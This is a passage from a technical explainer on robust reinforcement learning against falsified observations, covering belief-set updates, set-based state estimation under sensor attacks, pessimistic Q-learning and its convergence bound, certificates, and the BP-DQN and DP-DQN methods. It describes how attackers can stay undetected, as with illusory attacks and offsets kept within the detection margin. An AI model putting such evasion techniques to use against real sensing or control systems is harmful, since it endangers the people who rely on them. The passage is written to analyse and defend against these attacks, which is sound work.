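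The agent with the belief kept its perfect score under random noise of the same maximum size, but not under constant biases. This is consistent with the width formula, although CartPole's dynamics aren't pure translation and the scores varied widely between the five trained agents.

In another test, the attacker could falsify only the cart's position and the pole's angle, while the agent saw both speeds correctly. A single reading leaves a range of 0.10 for each falsified number, but the belief narrowed this to 0.0089 on average. When the agent knows the cart's speed, the cart's position changes by a known amount at each step, so the formula for pure translation applies. The position offsets must therefore have covered about 91% of the available range on average. If the attacker had shifted the position by a constant amount, its range would have stayed at 0.10.

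### How the dynamics change the belief

When the environment does more than shift every state by the same amount, it can shrink or stretch the belief. Suppose each step multiplies the distance between any two possible states by k. A reading from m steps ago then confines the current state to an interval of width 2εkᵐ.

The table shows the width of the belief after two readings when ε is 2. In every case, the first reading places the state between s − 1 and s + 3, where s is the true state.

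| Effect of one step on distances | Offsets +1, then +1 | Offsets +1, then −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Halves them | 2 | 1.5 |
| Leaves them unchanged | 4 | 2 |
| Doubles them | 4 | 3 |

Contracting dynamics let the agent narrow down the state despite a constant bias, because all the candidates move closer together regardless of the readings. If each step halves the distance between candidates, a belief of width 4 is less than 0.004 wide after ten steps. Expanding dynamics make old readings less useful, because a small uncertainty about an earlier state becomes a large uncertainty about the present one. For example, when a pole is starting to fall, a small difference in its angle grows quickly.

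Walls can also shrink a belief. Suppose the corridor ends at cell 10 and a robot that pushes against the end stays where it is. If the belief is cells 7 to 10, three moves to the right reduce it to cell 10 alone, and the attacker can't prevent this.

Some implementations give up part of this benefit to keep the calculation simple. For continuous states, Venkatesh and colleagues store the belief as a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. When a wall might have blocked the move from some of the candidate positions, they enlarge the box to cover both the old positions and the new ones. For example, a robot between 4.2 and 4.8 tries to move 0.5 to the right, with a wall at 5 and a rule that blocked moves leave it in place. If it started at or below 4.5, it is now between 4.7 and 5. If it started above 4.5, it hasn't moved. The exact belief therefore runs from 4.5 to 5, but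 the box runs from 4.2 to 5. The box still contains the true position, but the maximin rule has to guard against more possible positions than necessary.

Randomness makes the belief grow between readings. If the robot can slip by up to half a cell in either direction, each move adds half a cell to each end of the belief. A robot that knows its exact position will have a belief one cell wide after one move, unless the next reading rules some of it out.

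The update treats all possible moves alike, however improbable they are. If there's a one-in-a-million chance that the robot ends up anywhere in the building, M′ is the whole building after a single step, and the agent's history no longer helps narrow down the state. The same happens if slips follow a Gaussian distribution, which allows slips of any size. The agent could ignore very unlikely moves, but then the set would no longer be guaranteed to contain the true state. If it ignores moves with a total probability of one in a thousand at each step, the chance of losing the true state within 100 steps can reach about 10%.

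### Attacks that change slowly or look natural

The standard attack model lets the attacker jump from one extreme of the ball to the other between steps. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, argue that real disturbances rarely behave like this. Wind that blows from one direction now will probably blow from a similar direction a moment later. They therefore add a second limit, which bounds the change in the offset from one step to the next:

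|dₜ₊₁ − dₜ| ≤ δ.

Two offsets inside the ball can differ by at most 2ε, so limiting the change in offset per step to δ has no effect if δ is 2ε or more. Most of the experiments use δ = ε/5. An attacker then needs at least ten steps to move the offset from one extreme to the other, so on an open corridor the belief can't shrink to a point any sooner. After five steps, it's still at least half its original width.

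An agent that knows δ can also use it to bound how far it has moved. Suppose a robot isn't sure how far its wheels carried it, and its reading rises from 6 to 7. If δ is 0.4, the robot moved between 0.6 and 1.4 cells. The standard belief update doesn't use this bound, which wouldn't help in pure translation anyway because the robot already knows how far it has moved.

Liang and colleagues trained attackers under this limit against simulated walking and running robots. They suggest that repeated pushes in one direction make it harder to keep balance than pushes that alternate between left and right. Their defence trains a population of agents and a population of attackers against each other. It earned 45% more reward on average under slowly changing attacks than the strongest earlier defence.

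Liang and colleagues also found that the learned attack on one earlier defence, WocaR-RL, became weaker when they relaxed the limit. The best possible attack can't become weaker this way, since an attacker with a looser limit can still use all the same slow attacks. Their explanation is that the tighter limit leaves fewer attacks to search through, so training finds a good one more easily. Results against unrestricted learned attackers can therefore make a defence look safer than it is.

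In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) let the limit δ grow during the attack. They study constrained reinforcement learning, where the agent must also keep a safety cost below a threshold. At each step, δ increases by a fraction α of the size of the previous offset. For example, if ε is 1, δ starts at 0.2, α is 0.1 and the attacker always uses its full budget, then δ reaches 2 after 18 steps. From then on the attacker can jump anywhere in the ball, so the limit matters only early in the episode.

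*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) restricts the attacker differently, by requiring the false observations to look like normal ones. In a perfect illusory attack, every sequence of observations and actions has the same probability as it would without an attacker. A weaker version allows a small difference, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

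Their example has two starting states, with probabilities of one third and two thirds, and the agent makes a single choice. An attacker who always reports the wrong state cuts the average return from 1 to 0. But the agent then sees the rarer state two thirds of the time, which reveals the attack over repeated episodes. The attacker can stay hidden by always lying in the rarer state and lying half the time in the common one. The agent then sees each state as often as it would without an attack, and its average return falls to 1/6.

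An agent can't detect even the clumsier attack from its belief set, because the set only records which states are possible, and both reports are possible in every episode. To notice that a report comes up too often, the agent needs to compare frequencies.

When a constant bias gives the corridor robot readings of 5, 6 and 7, these are exactly what an unattacked robot would receive if it had started one cell further along. Whenever the false readings form a path that the agent could really have followed, the belief can never rule out the reported state, because every reading is in its own ball and each one after the first is reachable from the previous one.

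The dynamics determine how long the attacker can keep this up. If distances double at each step, a false path that starts 0.25 from the true one is 0.5, 1 and then 2 away over the next three steps. With ε = 2, the attacker then has to abandon it. If distances halve, the false path soon merges with the true one and does no more harm. If the dynamics only translate the state, the attacker can maintain the same error indefinitely.

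### When the belief is wrong or empty

Soundness depends on a correct ε and a correct model of the environment. If either is wrong, the update can discard the true state.

Suppose the attacker can shift the reading by two cells, but the corridor robot assumes a limit of one. For the same readings of 6, 6 and 4, its belief is {5, 6, 7}, then {6, 7}, then empty. The true cells were 4, 5 and 6, so the belief excluded the true cell from the first reading, but the robot only detected an error two steps later, when the belief became empty.

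The agent might never have found out. If the attacker adds 2 every time, the readings are 6, 7 and 8, and the belief moves along the corridor as {5, 6, 7}, {6, 7, 8} and {7, 8, 9}. It never becomes empty and never contains the true state. In pure translation, a belief based on an assumed limit e contains the true state only if no offset exceeds e in magnitude, but it becomes empty only if the offsets span more than 2e. An attacker can therefore exceed the limit undetected by keeping its offsets within 2e of each other. This is a serious problem with illusory attacks, because those described by Franzmeyer and colleagues don't require small offsets.

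A wrong model can mislead the robot as much as an attacker can. Suppose the robot's wheels are stuck at cell 4, but it believes it's moving right one cell per step. Its readings are accurate, and ε is 2.

| Attempted moves | Belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 6 |
| 1 | 3 to 6 |
| 2 | 4 to 6 |
| 3 | 5 and 6 |
| 4 | 6 |
| 5 | empty |

After four moves the robot is certain that it's at cell 6, but it's actually two cells away. A small belief set isn't evidence of an accurate one. It's also dangerous under the maximin rule, which allows riskier actions as the set shrinks.

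An attacker within the budget ε can never empty the belief on its own, so an empty belief proves that at least one assumption is false. The attacker may have exceeded ε, the model may be wrong, or the update may have a bug, but the empty belief doesn't show which of these happened or when. If the robot's model of pure translation is correct, the attacker's budget must be at least half the span of the offsets. Offsets that span five cells, for example, require a budget of at least 2.5 cells.

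If no candidates remain, the agent still has to act, so Venkatesh and colleagues have it fall back on the greedy rule at the observed state. The belief never became empty in their log of 50 trained agents on the five-by-five grid, with 100 episodes per agent. But their attackers obeyed the limit the agents assumed, and the agents had a correct model, so an empty belief would have indicated a bug.

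The greedy fallback is questionable outside such tests because it removes all protection just when the agent has proof that something is wrong. An attacker who can exceed ε could deliberately send two incompatible readings and then exploit the greedy rule. Restarting the belief from the ball around the latest reading would at least keep the one-step protection, and a larger ε would help if the original was too small. It might be better for a robot to stop if it can do so safely.

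### Set-membership estimation

Control engineers developed this kind of belief, which they call set-membership or set-based estimation, long before anyone applied it to reinforcement learning. The aim is to find every state a system could be in when its disturbances and measurement errors have known limits but unknown probabilities. *Resilient Set-based State Estimation for Linear Time-Invariant Systems Using Zonotopes* (Niazi, Alanwar and colleagues, 2022) traces it to a 1971 paper by Bertsekas and Rhodes, though Schweppe and Witsenhausen had each published on the problem in 1968.

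The same cycle applies here. A time update propagates the set, and a measurement update intersects it with the states consistent with the sensor readings. Much of the work concerns linear systems, where each coordinate of the next state is a weighted sum of the current coordinates, plus terms for the control input and a bounded disturbance. A box doesn't stay a box when such a system rotates or shears it, so Niazi and colleagues use zonotopes, which are linearly transformed and shifted cubes. Zonotopes remain zonotopes under linear dynamics and when the disturbance is added. Their intersections may not be zonotopes, but a slightly more general shape, the constrained zonotope, can represent them exactly.

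### Attacks on only some of the sensors

Engineers who study attacks usually assume that the system has several sensors and that the attacker controls only some of them but can falsify their readings by any amount. Ordinary intersection then fails, because one reading that is far off can make the set empty.

Niazi, Chong and colleagues (2023), in *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors*, solve this by considering groups of sensors. Suppose there are p sensors and the attacker controls at most q of them. For every group of p − q sensors, the estimator intersects the sets that the sensors allow to get the group's agreement set. The overall estimate is the union of all the agreement sets. At least one group contains only sensors the attacker doesn't control, so its agreement set contains the true state, and so does the union. By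 the same induction as before, the estimate contains the true state at every step, even if the attacker switches to different sensors between steps.

One of their examples has three sensors that measure the same quantity, each with an error of at most 0.1. The true value is 4, and the time update allows anything from −20 to 20. If the attacker controls only the first sensor, the measurements allow these ranges:

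- **Sensor 1:** −6.1 to −5.9
- **Sensor 2:** 3.88 to 4.08
- **Sensor 3:** 3.83 to 4.03

With at most one attacked sensor, the estimator groups the sensors in pairs. The first sensor's range doesn't overlap with either of the others, so two agreement sets are empty and the estimate is 3.88 to 4.03. If the attacker also controls the second sensor, it can make that sensor report about −6 as well. The estimator must then treat each sensor as its own group, and the estimate is two separate ranges, −6.12 to −5.9 and 3.83 to 4.03. A majority vote would pick the wrong range, and averaging the two would give a value near −1, where the system cannot be.

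An empty agreement set proves that the attacker controls at least one sensor in that group. This exposes large attacks, so an attacker who wants to remain undetected must keep its false readings close enough to overlap with the honest ones.

Under such stealthy attacks, several agreement sets can survive each step, and the estimator then has to propagate all of them and split each one again. Niazi and colleagues' 2022 paper shows that the number of sets after k steps can be on the order of ηᵏ, where η is the number of groups. With three sensors and one attacked, η is 3, so ten steps could produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sets. The estimator can safely delete empty sets and sets that lie inside others. It can also enclose overlapping sets in a single larger one, which keeps the true state inside but adds some impossible states.

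Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, study the case where there is no noise and the attacker can't switch sensors. They prove that a union of intersections like the one above contains exactly the plausible states. The number of states in it depends on whether the system would still be observable with fewer sensors, meaning that the remaining sensors' readings over time would be enough to determine the state. As before, q is the number of attacked sensors.

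- If the system stays observable after losing any 2q sensors, only the true state remains.
- If it stays observable only after losing any q sensors, the number of candidates is finite.
- If it doesn't even survive the loss of some q sensors, the attacker can leave infinitely many candidates.

If a robot has three position sensors and an attacker controls one, the readings leave a single candidate position. If the attacker controls two, they leave at most three candidates, and if the attacker controls all three, the readings alone can't rule out any position. A reinforcement learning agent is in the same situation when an observation attack affects every coordinate. It has no unattacked sensors to compare with, so its readings can exclude states only because ε limits how far they can be from the true state.

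## How is the pessimistic Q-function learned, and what is proved about it?

The maximin rule needs accurate Q-values to compare, but Q-values learned without an attacker don't account for the harm that later false observations will cause. Sun and Zheng therefore simulate an attacker during training.

### Algorithm 1, line by line

The simplest version of the method stores Q-values in a table, all initially zero, and uses the whole ε-ball instead of a belief set. At each time step, the training program does the following.

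1. It works out the agent's maximin policy, π, from the current table.
2. It works out the attacker's best response: ω(s) = argmin over s̃ in B(s) of Q(s,π(s̃)). The attacker knows how the agent reacts to every observation, and picks the one that leads to the action with the lowest value at the true state.
3. It generates the perturbed observation, s̃ = ω(s).
4. The agent usually takes the action π(s̃), but sometimes takes a random action so that it explores.
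5. The environment pays the reward R and moves to the next true state, s′.
6. The program moves Q(s,a) a fraction α, the learning rate, of the way towards the target R + γQ(s′, π(ω(s′))).

The last step simulates a second attack, on the next state s′. It computes what the attacker would report there, what action the agent would take in response, and the value of that action at s′.

Suppose the doorway robot has learned these Q-values. Stopping is now worth more near the doorway, because help arrives sooner there.

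| Action | At 2.7 m | At 3.2 m | At 3.7 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | −10 | 8 | 10 |
| Stop | 1 | 2 | 4 |

With ε = 0.5, the robot stops at readings of 2.7 and 3.2 metres and turns at 3.7. If it is really at 3.7 metres, the attacker reports 3.2, because stopping at 3.7 has a value of 4 and turning has a value of 10. If the robot reached 3.7 metres by driving forward, with a reward of −1 and γ = 0.9, the target for driving forward is −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6. If the old value of driving forward was 0 and α is 0.1, the new value is 0.26.

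The attacker in step 2 looks only one step ahead, but it compares Q-values, which include future rewards. If the table held the exact values for this agent and this attacker, the attacker's response would be the best attack over the whole episode. During training the values are still inaccurate, so the simulated attacker can be weaker than a real one.

### Why training can use true states

The training program creates the false observations itself, so it knows both s and s̃. It needs s because rewards and transitions depend on the true state. If the robot is at 2.7 metres, reads 3.2, turns and hits the wall, the −10 should go in the entry for turning at 2.7. Putting it in the entry for 3.2 would teach the robot that turning at the edge of the doorway is dangerous.

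Once deployed, the agent can't tell which entry applies, but it has also stopped learning and has no entry to update.

Sun and Zheng's method chooses actions from perturbed observations in both training and testing. They say that two earlier defences, SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN, choose actions from true states in training but from perturbed ones in testing, and they blame this mismatch for some of those defences' poor results.

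### The papers use different targets

Algorithm 1 uses the maximin rule to choose the next action, then values that action at the true next state. The deep version of the method instead uses the worst-case value itself:

y = R + γ max over a′ of min over m in M of Q(m,a′).

Venkatesh and colleagues also use a worst-case value, but they take the minimum over the intersection of the propagated belief and the ball around the true next state. The deployed agent has to use the ball around the perturbed observation instead.

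For the robot that drives forward to 3.7 metres and reads 3.2, the targets are all different. This table assumes that the robot's history doesn't rule out any of the three positions.

| Target | Value used for the next state | Target for driving forward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 10, for turning at 3.7 m | 8 |
| Worst case over the ball around the true state (3.2 and 3.7 m) | 8, for turning at 3.2 m | 6.2 |
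| Algorithm 1 | 4, for stopping at 3.7 m | 2.6 |
| Worst case over the ball around the observation (all three positions) | 1, for stopping at 2.7 m | −0.1 |

The deep target is at least as pessimistic as Algorithm 1's if the learned belief is sound. The target of Venkatesh and colleagues is usually pessimistic too, but it can be higher than Algorithm 1's, as it is here, because it comes from searching a set that the attacker hasn't shifted.

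Algorithm 1's target describes the attack more accurately than a worst-case target does. An observation attack can make a robot at 3.7 metres choose a bad action, but it can't move the robot to 2.7 metres. A worst-case target treats the robot as if it were at the worst candidate position, and this error can build up over many steps.

Suppose a robot is two steps from the gold in a corridor where moving forward is always right. An ordinary step gives a reward of −1, the last step gives 10, γ is 0.9, and the attacker can shift the reading by one cell. The attack is harmless because the robot moves forward whatever it reads, so Algorithm 1 learns the correct value, −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. But if the robot keeps no history, the worst-case target includes the possibility that it is still two steps away after moving. The value x of moving forward must then satisfy x = −1 + 0.9x, so x = −10, which is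 the value of walking forever. With γ = 1 the equation has no solution, and each update lowers the value further. A belief set that rules out the old cell prevents this.

The printed pseudocode for the deep version stores the belief Mₜ, which describes the state before the action, but uses it in a target that should describe the state after the action. This may be an indexing error, since the main text appears to pair the belief with the next state.

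### Why the values may never settle

The usual proof that Q-learning converges relies on its update being a contraction. The distance between two Q-tables is the largest difference between matching entries. An update is a contraction if it multiplies the distance between any two tables by at most a fixed factor below 1. Repeating such an update leads to the same final table from any starting point.

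The ordinary update shrinks the distance by a factor of γ. If corresponding entries differ by at most 10, the highest entries for a state also differ by at most 10, and the update multiplies this difference by γ. Sun and Zheng prove the same for a fixed agent and a fixed attacker. *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* (2025) and *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) prove versions where only the agent is fixed and the attacker responds to the changing values.

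Algorithm 1 also changes the agent's policy, and the proof then fails. Sun and Zheng give an example with three states and three actions. Every action leads to s₂, and the attacker may report any state, so the agent always considers all three states possible.

| Table | Action | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q₁ | a₁ | 12 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Q₁ | a₂ | 12 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Q₁ | a₃ | 12 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
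| Q₂ | a₁ | 4 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Q₂ | a₂ | 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Q₂ | a₃ | 4 | 1 | −3 | −3 |

The tables differ most at s₂ under a₂, where the distance is 10 − 0 = 10. An agent using Q₁ picks a₁, which is worth 11 at s₂, while an agent using Q₂ picks a₂, which is worth 0 there. The rewards are the same, so after one update the tables differ by 11γ. This is more than 10 if γ is above 10/11, or about 0.91. With γ = 0.99, the distance grows from 10 to 10.89.

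Even with a small discount factor, a tiny change in the table can cause a large jump in the target. This can happen when two actions have almost the same worst case at s₃ but very different values at s₂, because the change can switch the agent's choice between them.

The values converge in this example, even though it invalidates the convergence proof. Every action leads to s₂, so each update sets the table to the rewards plus one common constant. The constant doesn't affect which action is best, so the policy stops changing after the first update and the values settle.

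They don't always settle, though. Take two states, A and B, and let the attacker report either one at any time.

- **In A:** action 1 ends the episode with a reward of 10, and action 2 ends it with 5.
- **In B:** action 1 ends the episode with a reward of 1, and action 2 costs 6 and leads to A.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and every entry is updated in each round. When the agent's policy is action 1, the value of action 2 in B becomes −6 + 0.9 × 10 = 3. Action 2 now has a worst case of 3, compared with 1 for action 1, so the agent switches to action 2. But the agent would then take action 2 in A as well, so the value of action 2 in B falls to −6 + 0.9 × 5 = −1.5. The agent switches back, and the cycle repeats forever. With a small learning rate, the value of action 2 in B instead hovers around 1, where the two actions tie.

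Sun and Zheng link the lack of convergence to the possibility that no single policy is best from every starting state. In this example, the updates cycle even though always taking action 1 is better from both states than any other policy that fixes one action per observation.

The worst-case target can avoid this problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives a short proof that taking a minimum, like taking a maximum, can't increase the distance between two tables. A worst-case target over fixed sets is therefore a contraction. In Sun and Zheng's example, the two worst-case values are 3 and −1, so the distance falls from 10 to 4γ. In the cycling example, the value of action 2 in B settles at −5.1, so the agent correctly prefers action 1. That value is still far below 3, the real value of moving to A and then taking action 1.

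*Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (2019) uses the same property to prove that Q-learning from samples converges when its target mixes a maximum and a minimum. However, these proofs don't establish convergence for belief sets, because the belief depends on the agent's history. The same state and action can therefore have different targets on different visits, and the agent's changing behaviour affects which beliefs occur. Venkatesh and colleagues cite Sun and Zheng's example as a reason their own target may not converge, but the example applies to Algorithm 1's target.

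Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, study a different robust update, which isn't a contraction. They prove that the ordinary optimal Q-function is still a fixed point of this update if false observations never change which action is best. The doorway robot violates this condition, because stopping is best at 2.7 metres and turning is best at 3.2.

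### Theorem 1

Sun and Zheng can still limit how much the agent loses, even if the values never settle. They analyse a simplified version called pessimistic Q-iteration, which knows the transition probabilities and updates every entry at once. The theorem therefore leaves out the errors that come from sampling, exploration and neural networks. It states that

limsup as n → ∞ of ‖Q* − Qⁿ‖ ≤ (1 + γ)/(1 − γ)² · Δ,

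where Δ = 2εγ(l_r + l_p|S|R_max/(1 − γ)).

- **Q*** is the optimal Q-function without an attacker.
- **Qⁿ** is the true value of following the policy from round n against the simulated attacker from that round. The table computed in round n, written Qₙ below, may be different.
- **‖·‖** is the largest difference over all states and actions.
- **limsup** is the highest level that the gap keeps approaching in the long run, so the statement makes sense even if the policies cycle.
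- **l_r** limits how much the reward can change per unit of distance between states.
- **l_p** does the same for the probability of moving to any particular next state.
- **|S|** is the number of states.
- **R_max** is the largest reward, so R_max/(1 − γ) is the largest possible return.

The expression in brackets limits how fast Q-values can change with distance, which the maximin section called L. The proof has four steps.

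1. If two states are a distance d apart, their rewards differ by at most l_r·d. Each of the |S| transition probabilities differs by at most l_p·d, and each multiplies a future value of at most R_max/(1 − γ). The Q-values therefore differ by at most L·d.
2. One maximin choice therefore loses at most 2εL, as before. After discounting, one round of pessimistic updates differs from one round of ordinary updates by at most Δ = 2εγL.
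3. Each round shrinks the old error by a factor of γ and adds at most Δ. In the long run, the table is therefore at most Δ/(1 − γ) from Q*.
4. The agent acts on this inaccurate table at every step, so the losses accumulate again. The gap is at most (2γ × Δ/(1 − γ) + Δ)/(1 − γ), which simplifies to the bound in the theorem.

The proof has a gap between its first two steps. Sun and Zheng prove the first step for the exact value of a fixed agent and attacker, but in the second they apply it to Qₙ, an intermediate table that may not be the value of any fixed pair. The gap is easy to close if no reward exceeds R_max in magnitude. The tables start at zero, so by induction no entry exceeds R_max/(1 − γ) in magnitude, and the argument in step 1 then works for every Qₙ.

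However, the paper only assumes that rewards don't exceed R_max from above. If a task has costs but no positive rewards, R_max can be 0. The transition term then vanishes, even if a small difference in position decides whether the robot drives off a cliff. The printed bound can therefore be far too small, and the theorem needs the stronger assumption. (The last line of the proof of step 2 also drops a factor of 2, but the theorem includes it.)

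The repaired argument also applies to attackers not covered by the theorem's statement. Step 2 assumes only that the observation is within ε of the true state, so the same bound holds if a different attacker replaces the simulated one after training.

### What the bound means in numbers

With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of Δ is 1.99/0.0001 = 19,900. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, every return lies between −100 and 100, so the expected returns of two policies can differ by at most 200. The bound is therefore informative only if it is below 200, which requires Δ below about 0.01.

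Suppose a five-by-five grid has these rewards and deterministic moves, and an attacker can shift the observed position by one cell. Moving right from two neighbouring cells leads to two different cells, so a transition probability can change from 0 to 1 over a distance of one cell, and l_p is 1. Even ignoring l_r, L is 25 × 100 = 2,500 and Δ is 2 × 0.99 × 2,500 = 4,950. The theorem limits the loss to about 98.5 million, although the loss cannot exceed 200.

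For continuous states, |S| is infinite, so the bound doesn't limit the loss. Venkatesh and colleagues note that their grid falls outside the theorem because it uses γ = 1 and has discrete dynamics. Only γ = 1 excludes it, since any finite grid meets the smoothness conditions if the constants are large enough.

The theorem shows that the loss shrinks in proportion to ε when the other quantities stay fixed. It compares the agent with the optimum without an attacker, so some of the gap may be unavoidable. Sun and Zheng would prefer to compare the agent with the best return possible under attack from each starting state, but they leave that problem open.

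The squared term (1 − γ)² is common in results of this kind. For ordinary value iteration with an error of at most e in each round, the standard bound on the loss is 2γe/(1 − γ)². *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) gives an example that reaches this bound. It also shows that an agent can reduce the bound to 2γe/(1 − γ) by cycling through all the policies it has generated, which lowers it from 19,800e to 198e when γ = 0.99. The example doesn't show that Theorem 1 is as tight as possible, because it uses errors in both directions and pessimistic updates only err downwards.

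A simpler argument gives a much better guarantee for an agent that learns Q* without an attacker and applies the maximin rule only when it acts. Each choice loses at most 2εL as measured by Q*, so the discounted losses add up to at most 2εL/(1 − γ), and the gap in Q-values is at most Δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the bound on this gap is 100Δ instead of 19,900Δ. Theorem 1 therefore gives no reason to prefer pessimistic training over ordinary training. Venkatesh and colleagues later tested this choice in experiments.

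This guarantee can still be weak. In Zhang and colleagues' three-state example, it allows the agent to lose its entire return of 100. On the five-by-five grid, 100Δ is also far above 200.

The simpler argument also works for belief sets, since a sound belief lies inside the ball and contains the true state. Theorem 1, however, covers only the memoryless ball. Extending it to beliefs would require a table indexed by both state and belief, because the agent's action at a given state would depend on its history.

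### Certificates for one trained policy

Theorem 1 is very loose because the same constants must hold for every task. Another approach is to calculate a lower bound on the return of one trained policy under any allowed attack. This bound covers the whole episode, whereas CARRL's certificate covers a single action.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, do this for policies that add Gaussian noise to each observation before choosing an action. The noise makes a small attack hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the attacker shifts an observation by at most ε, the probability of any event changes by at most

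2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

For example, suppose a policy's return always lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.9 without an attacker. If ε is half of σ, the attack can change any probability by at most 0.197, so the average return can't fall below about 0.70. If the average comes from 10,000 simulated episodes, allowing another 0.016 for sampling error gives a lower bound of about 0.69 with 99% confidence. The paper's method uses the same idea, but finds the worst distribution of returns by solving a two-variable optimization problem.

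The attack model is narrower than the one in Theorem 1. The budget covers the whole episode instead of each step, and the calculation assumes that the attacker uses it all on the first observation. The difference is large in long episodes. Venkatesh and colleagues let their CartPole attacker shift each of four readings by 0.05 at every step, which over 500 steps gives a combined Euclidean length of √(500 × 4 × 0.05²) ≈ 2.24. With the noise level of 0.2 that Li, Panda and Xiang use on CartPole, and assuming the same units, the formula gives a change in probability of almost 1, so the certificate would guarantee almost nothing.

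The researchers computed certificates for CartPole, a simulated lunar lander and a machine that wears out. They trained some policies only to maximize average return and others to also avoid variable returns. The cautious policies generally had higher certified returns, especially with large attack budgets, but too much caution lowered them. In the machine task, a repair costs 2 and a breakdown costs 5. A cautious policy repairs the machine earlier, so a slightly false reading is less likely to change its decision. An overcautious policy wastes money on unnecessary repairs.

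*CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) includes the certificate in training by rewarding policies that tolerate larger attacks. But these certificates apply only if the deployed policy adds the noise, which can reduce performance. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), adding noise with σ = 0.10 cut the success rate to about 65% with no attacker present. The researchers therefore deployed the policy without noise and used the certificate only to check the policy's smoothness.

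Noise would also cause trouble for an agent with a belief set, because one large error could make it rule out the true state if it saw only the noisy observations. On small problems, researchers could calculate the worst case exactly. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) does this for a fixed policy with a finite memory, by repeatedly updating a value for each pair of true state and memory state. On a five-by-five grid, the belief set could serve as the memory state, and the result would hold for every attack within the budget, including attacks that no learned attacker has found.

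## How is the method scaled to continuous states and images, and how well did it do?

For continuous states and images, Sun and Zheng replaced the exact belief set with a small number of candidate states proposed by a neural network. The agent still applies the maximin rule, but over these candidates. The method has two versions, BP-DQN for states made up of a few numbers and DP-DQN for images.

### Why the exact update becomes infeasible

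The Atari experiments shrink each frame to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels, or 7,056 numbers. With an attack budget of 15/255, every pixel can take at least 16 brightness levels, so the ε-ball contains at least 16⁷⁰⁵⁶ images, a number with about 8,500 digits.

Intersecting two ε-balls is still easy, because under the ℓ∞ norm each ball is a box and the agent can compare the limits pixel by pixel. The propagated belief is harder to handle because many pixels change together when, for example, the ball in Pong moves. The images that can follow from a given set of images therefore form a complicated shape with no short description. The agent would have to intersect this shape with a box and then find the worst member of the intersection.

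The problem is much milder with only two or three coordinates. Sun and Zheng tested BP-DQN on a two-dimensional position, for which Venkatesh and colleagues later used a box guaranteed to contain the true state. But the box requires a model of how the environment changes, while BP-DQN's network can learn from recorded episodes without one.

### BP-DQN: thirty candidates from the agent's history

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary of it. BP-DQN uses a particle-filter recurrent network, which keeps 30 such summaries, called particles. At each step, BP-DQN does the following:

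1. It updates all 30 particles with the latest observation and action, and reweights them by a version of Bayes' rule, so that particles that fit the history better get more weight.
2. It converts each particle into a predicted state.
3. It treats the 30 predicted states as the belief set and takes the action with the highest worst-case Q-value over them.

The maximin rule ignores the weights, so an unlikely candidate counts as much as a likely one.

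Sun and Zheng first trained this network on 30 episodes in which both the agent and the attacker acted at random. They then took an ordinary DQN that had learned without an attacker and trained it for another million frames with the belief set and a simulated attack.

During this training, the program discards any candidate outside the ε-ball around the current observation. The printed pseudocode for testing omits that step and builds each belief only from earlier observations and actions. An agent that followed it exactly would ignore its newest observation at every step except the first. This may be an error in the write-up, but it matters for the results because an attacker can't mislead an agent with an observation it hasn't used yet.

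### DP-DQN: four cleaned-up images

DP-DQN relies on a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns to remove noise. Its training adds noise to a clean image x₀ in many small steps:

xᵢ = √(1 − βᵢ) xᵢ₋₁ + √βᵢ z,

where z is random Gaussian noise and βᵢ sets the amount added at step i. A network learns to reverse these steps. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and runs every step in reverse. DP-DQN instead starts from the perturbed observation, which is already close to a real game image, and runs only the last few steps. This removes much of the attacker's noise and leaves the rest of the picture more or less alone.

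Each reverse step is partly random, so repeating the process gives slightly different images. DP-DQN produces four images and applies the maximin rule to them. It uses only the current frame, so the resulting "belief" contains no information from the agent's past actions.

The diffusion model slightly changes even a clean frame. During training, the program therefore stores cleaned versions of the true states, so the Q-network learns from the kind of image it will receive later.

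The standard version, DP-DQN-O, runs 10 reverse steps for budgets of 1/255 and 3/255, and 30 for 15/255. The faster version, DP-DQN-F, uses progressive distillation, which trains a second model to do in one step what the first does in two. Repeating this process reduces a 1,024-step model to an 8-step one. DP-DQN-F needs one to four of these larger steps per image.

### What the learned beliefs give up

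Neither version guarantees that the true state stays in the belief set. The proof requires the agent to keep every state it can't rule out, and a network that proposes 30 candidates, or four, doesn't do this. When positions are continuous, the set will almost never contain the exact true state, so the agent relies on one of its candidates being close enough to reveal the danger.

Suppose the network gives a probability of 5% to the positions from which turning would hit the wall. Thirty independent candidates would all miss those positions about 21% of the time, and four would all miss them about 81% of the time. Each such miss makes the agent less cautious, because leaving states out of a minimum can only raise it. An attacker who knows where the robot is can wait for the steps when a miss matters.

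The random training episodes are another weakness of BP-DQN. If the random attacker draws a fresh offset at each step, the errors tend to cancel, and the network can learn to average them out. A constant bias doesn't cancel and could shift all 30 candidates in the same direction. Sun and Zheng don't report testing against a constant bias.

DP-DQN also loses the warning that an empty belief set gives, because the diffusion model returns four plausible images whatever it receives.

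### The defences used for comparison

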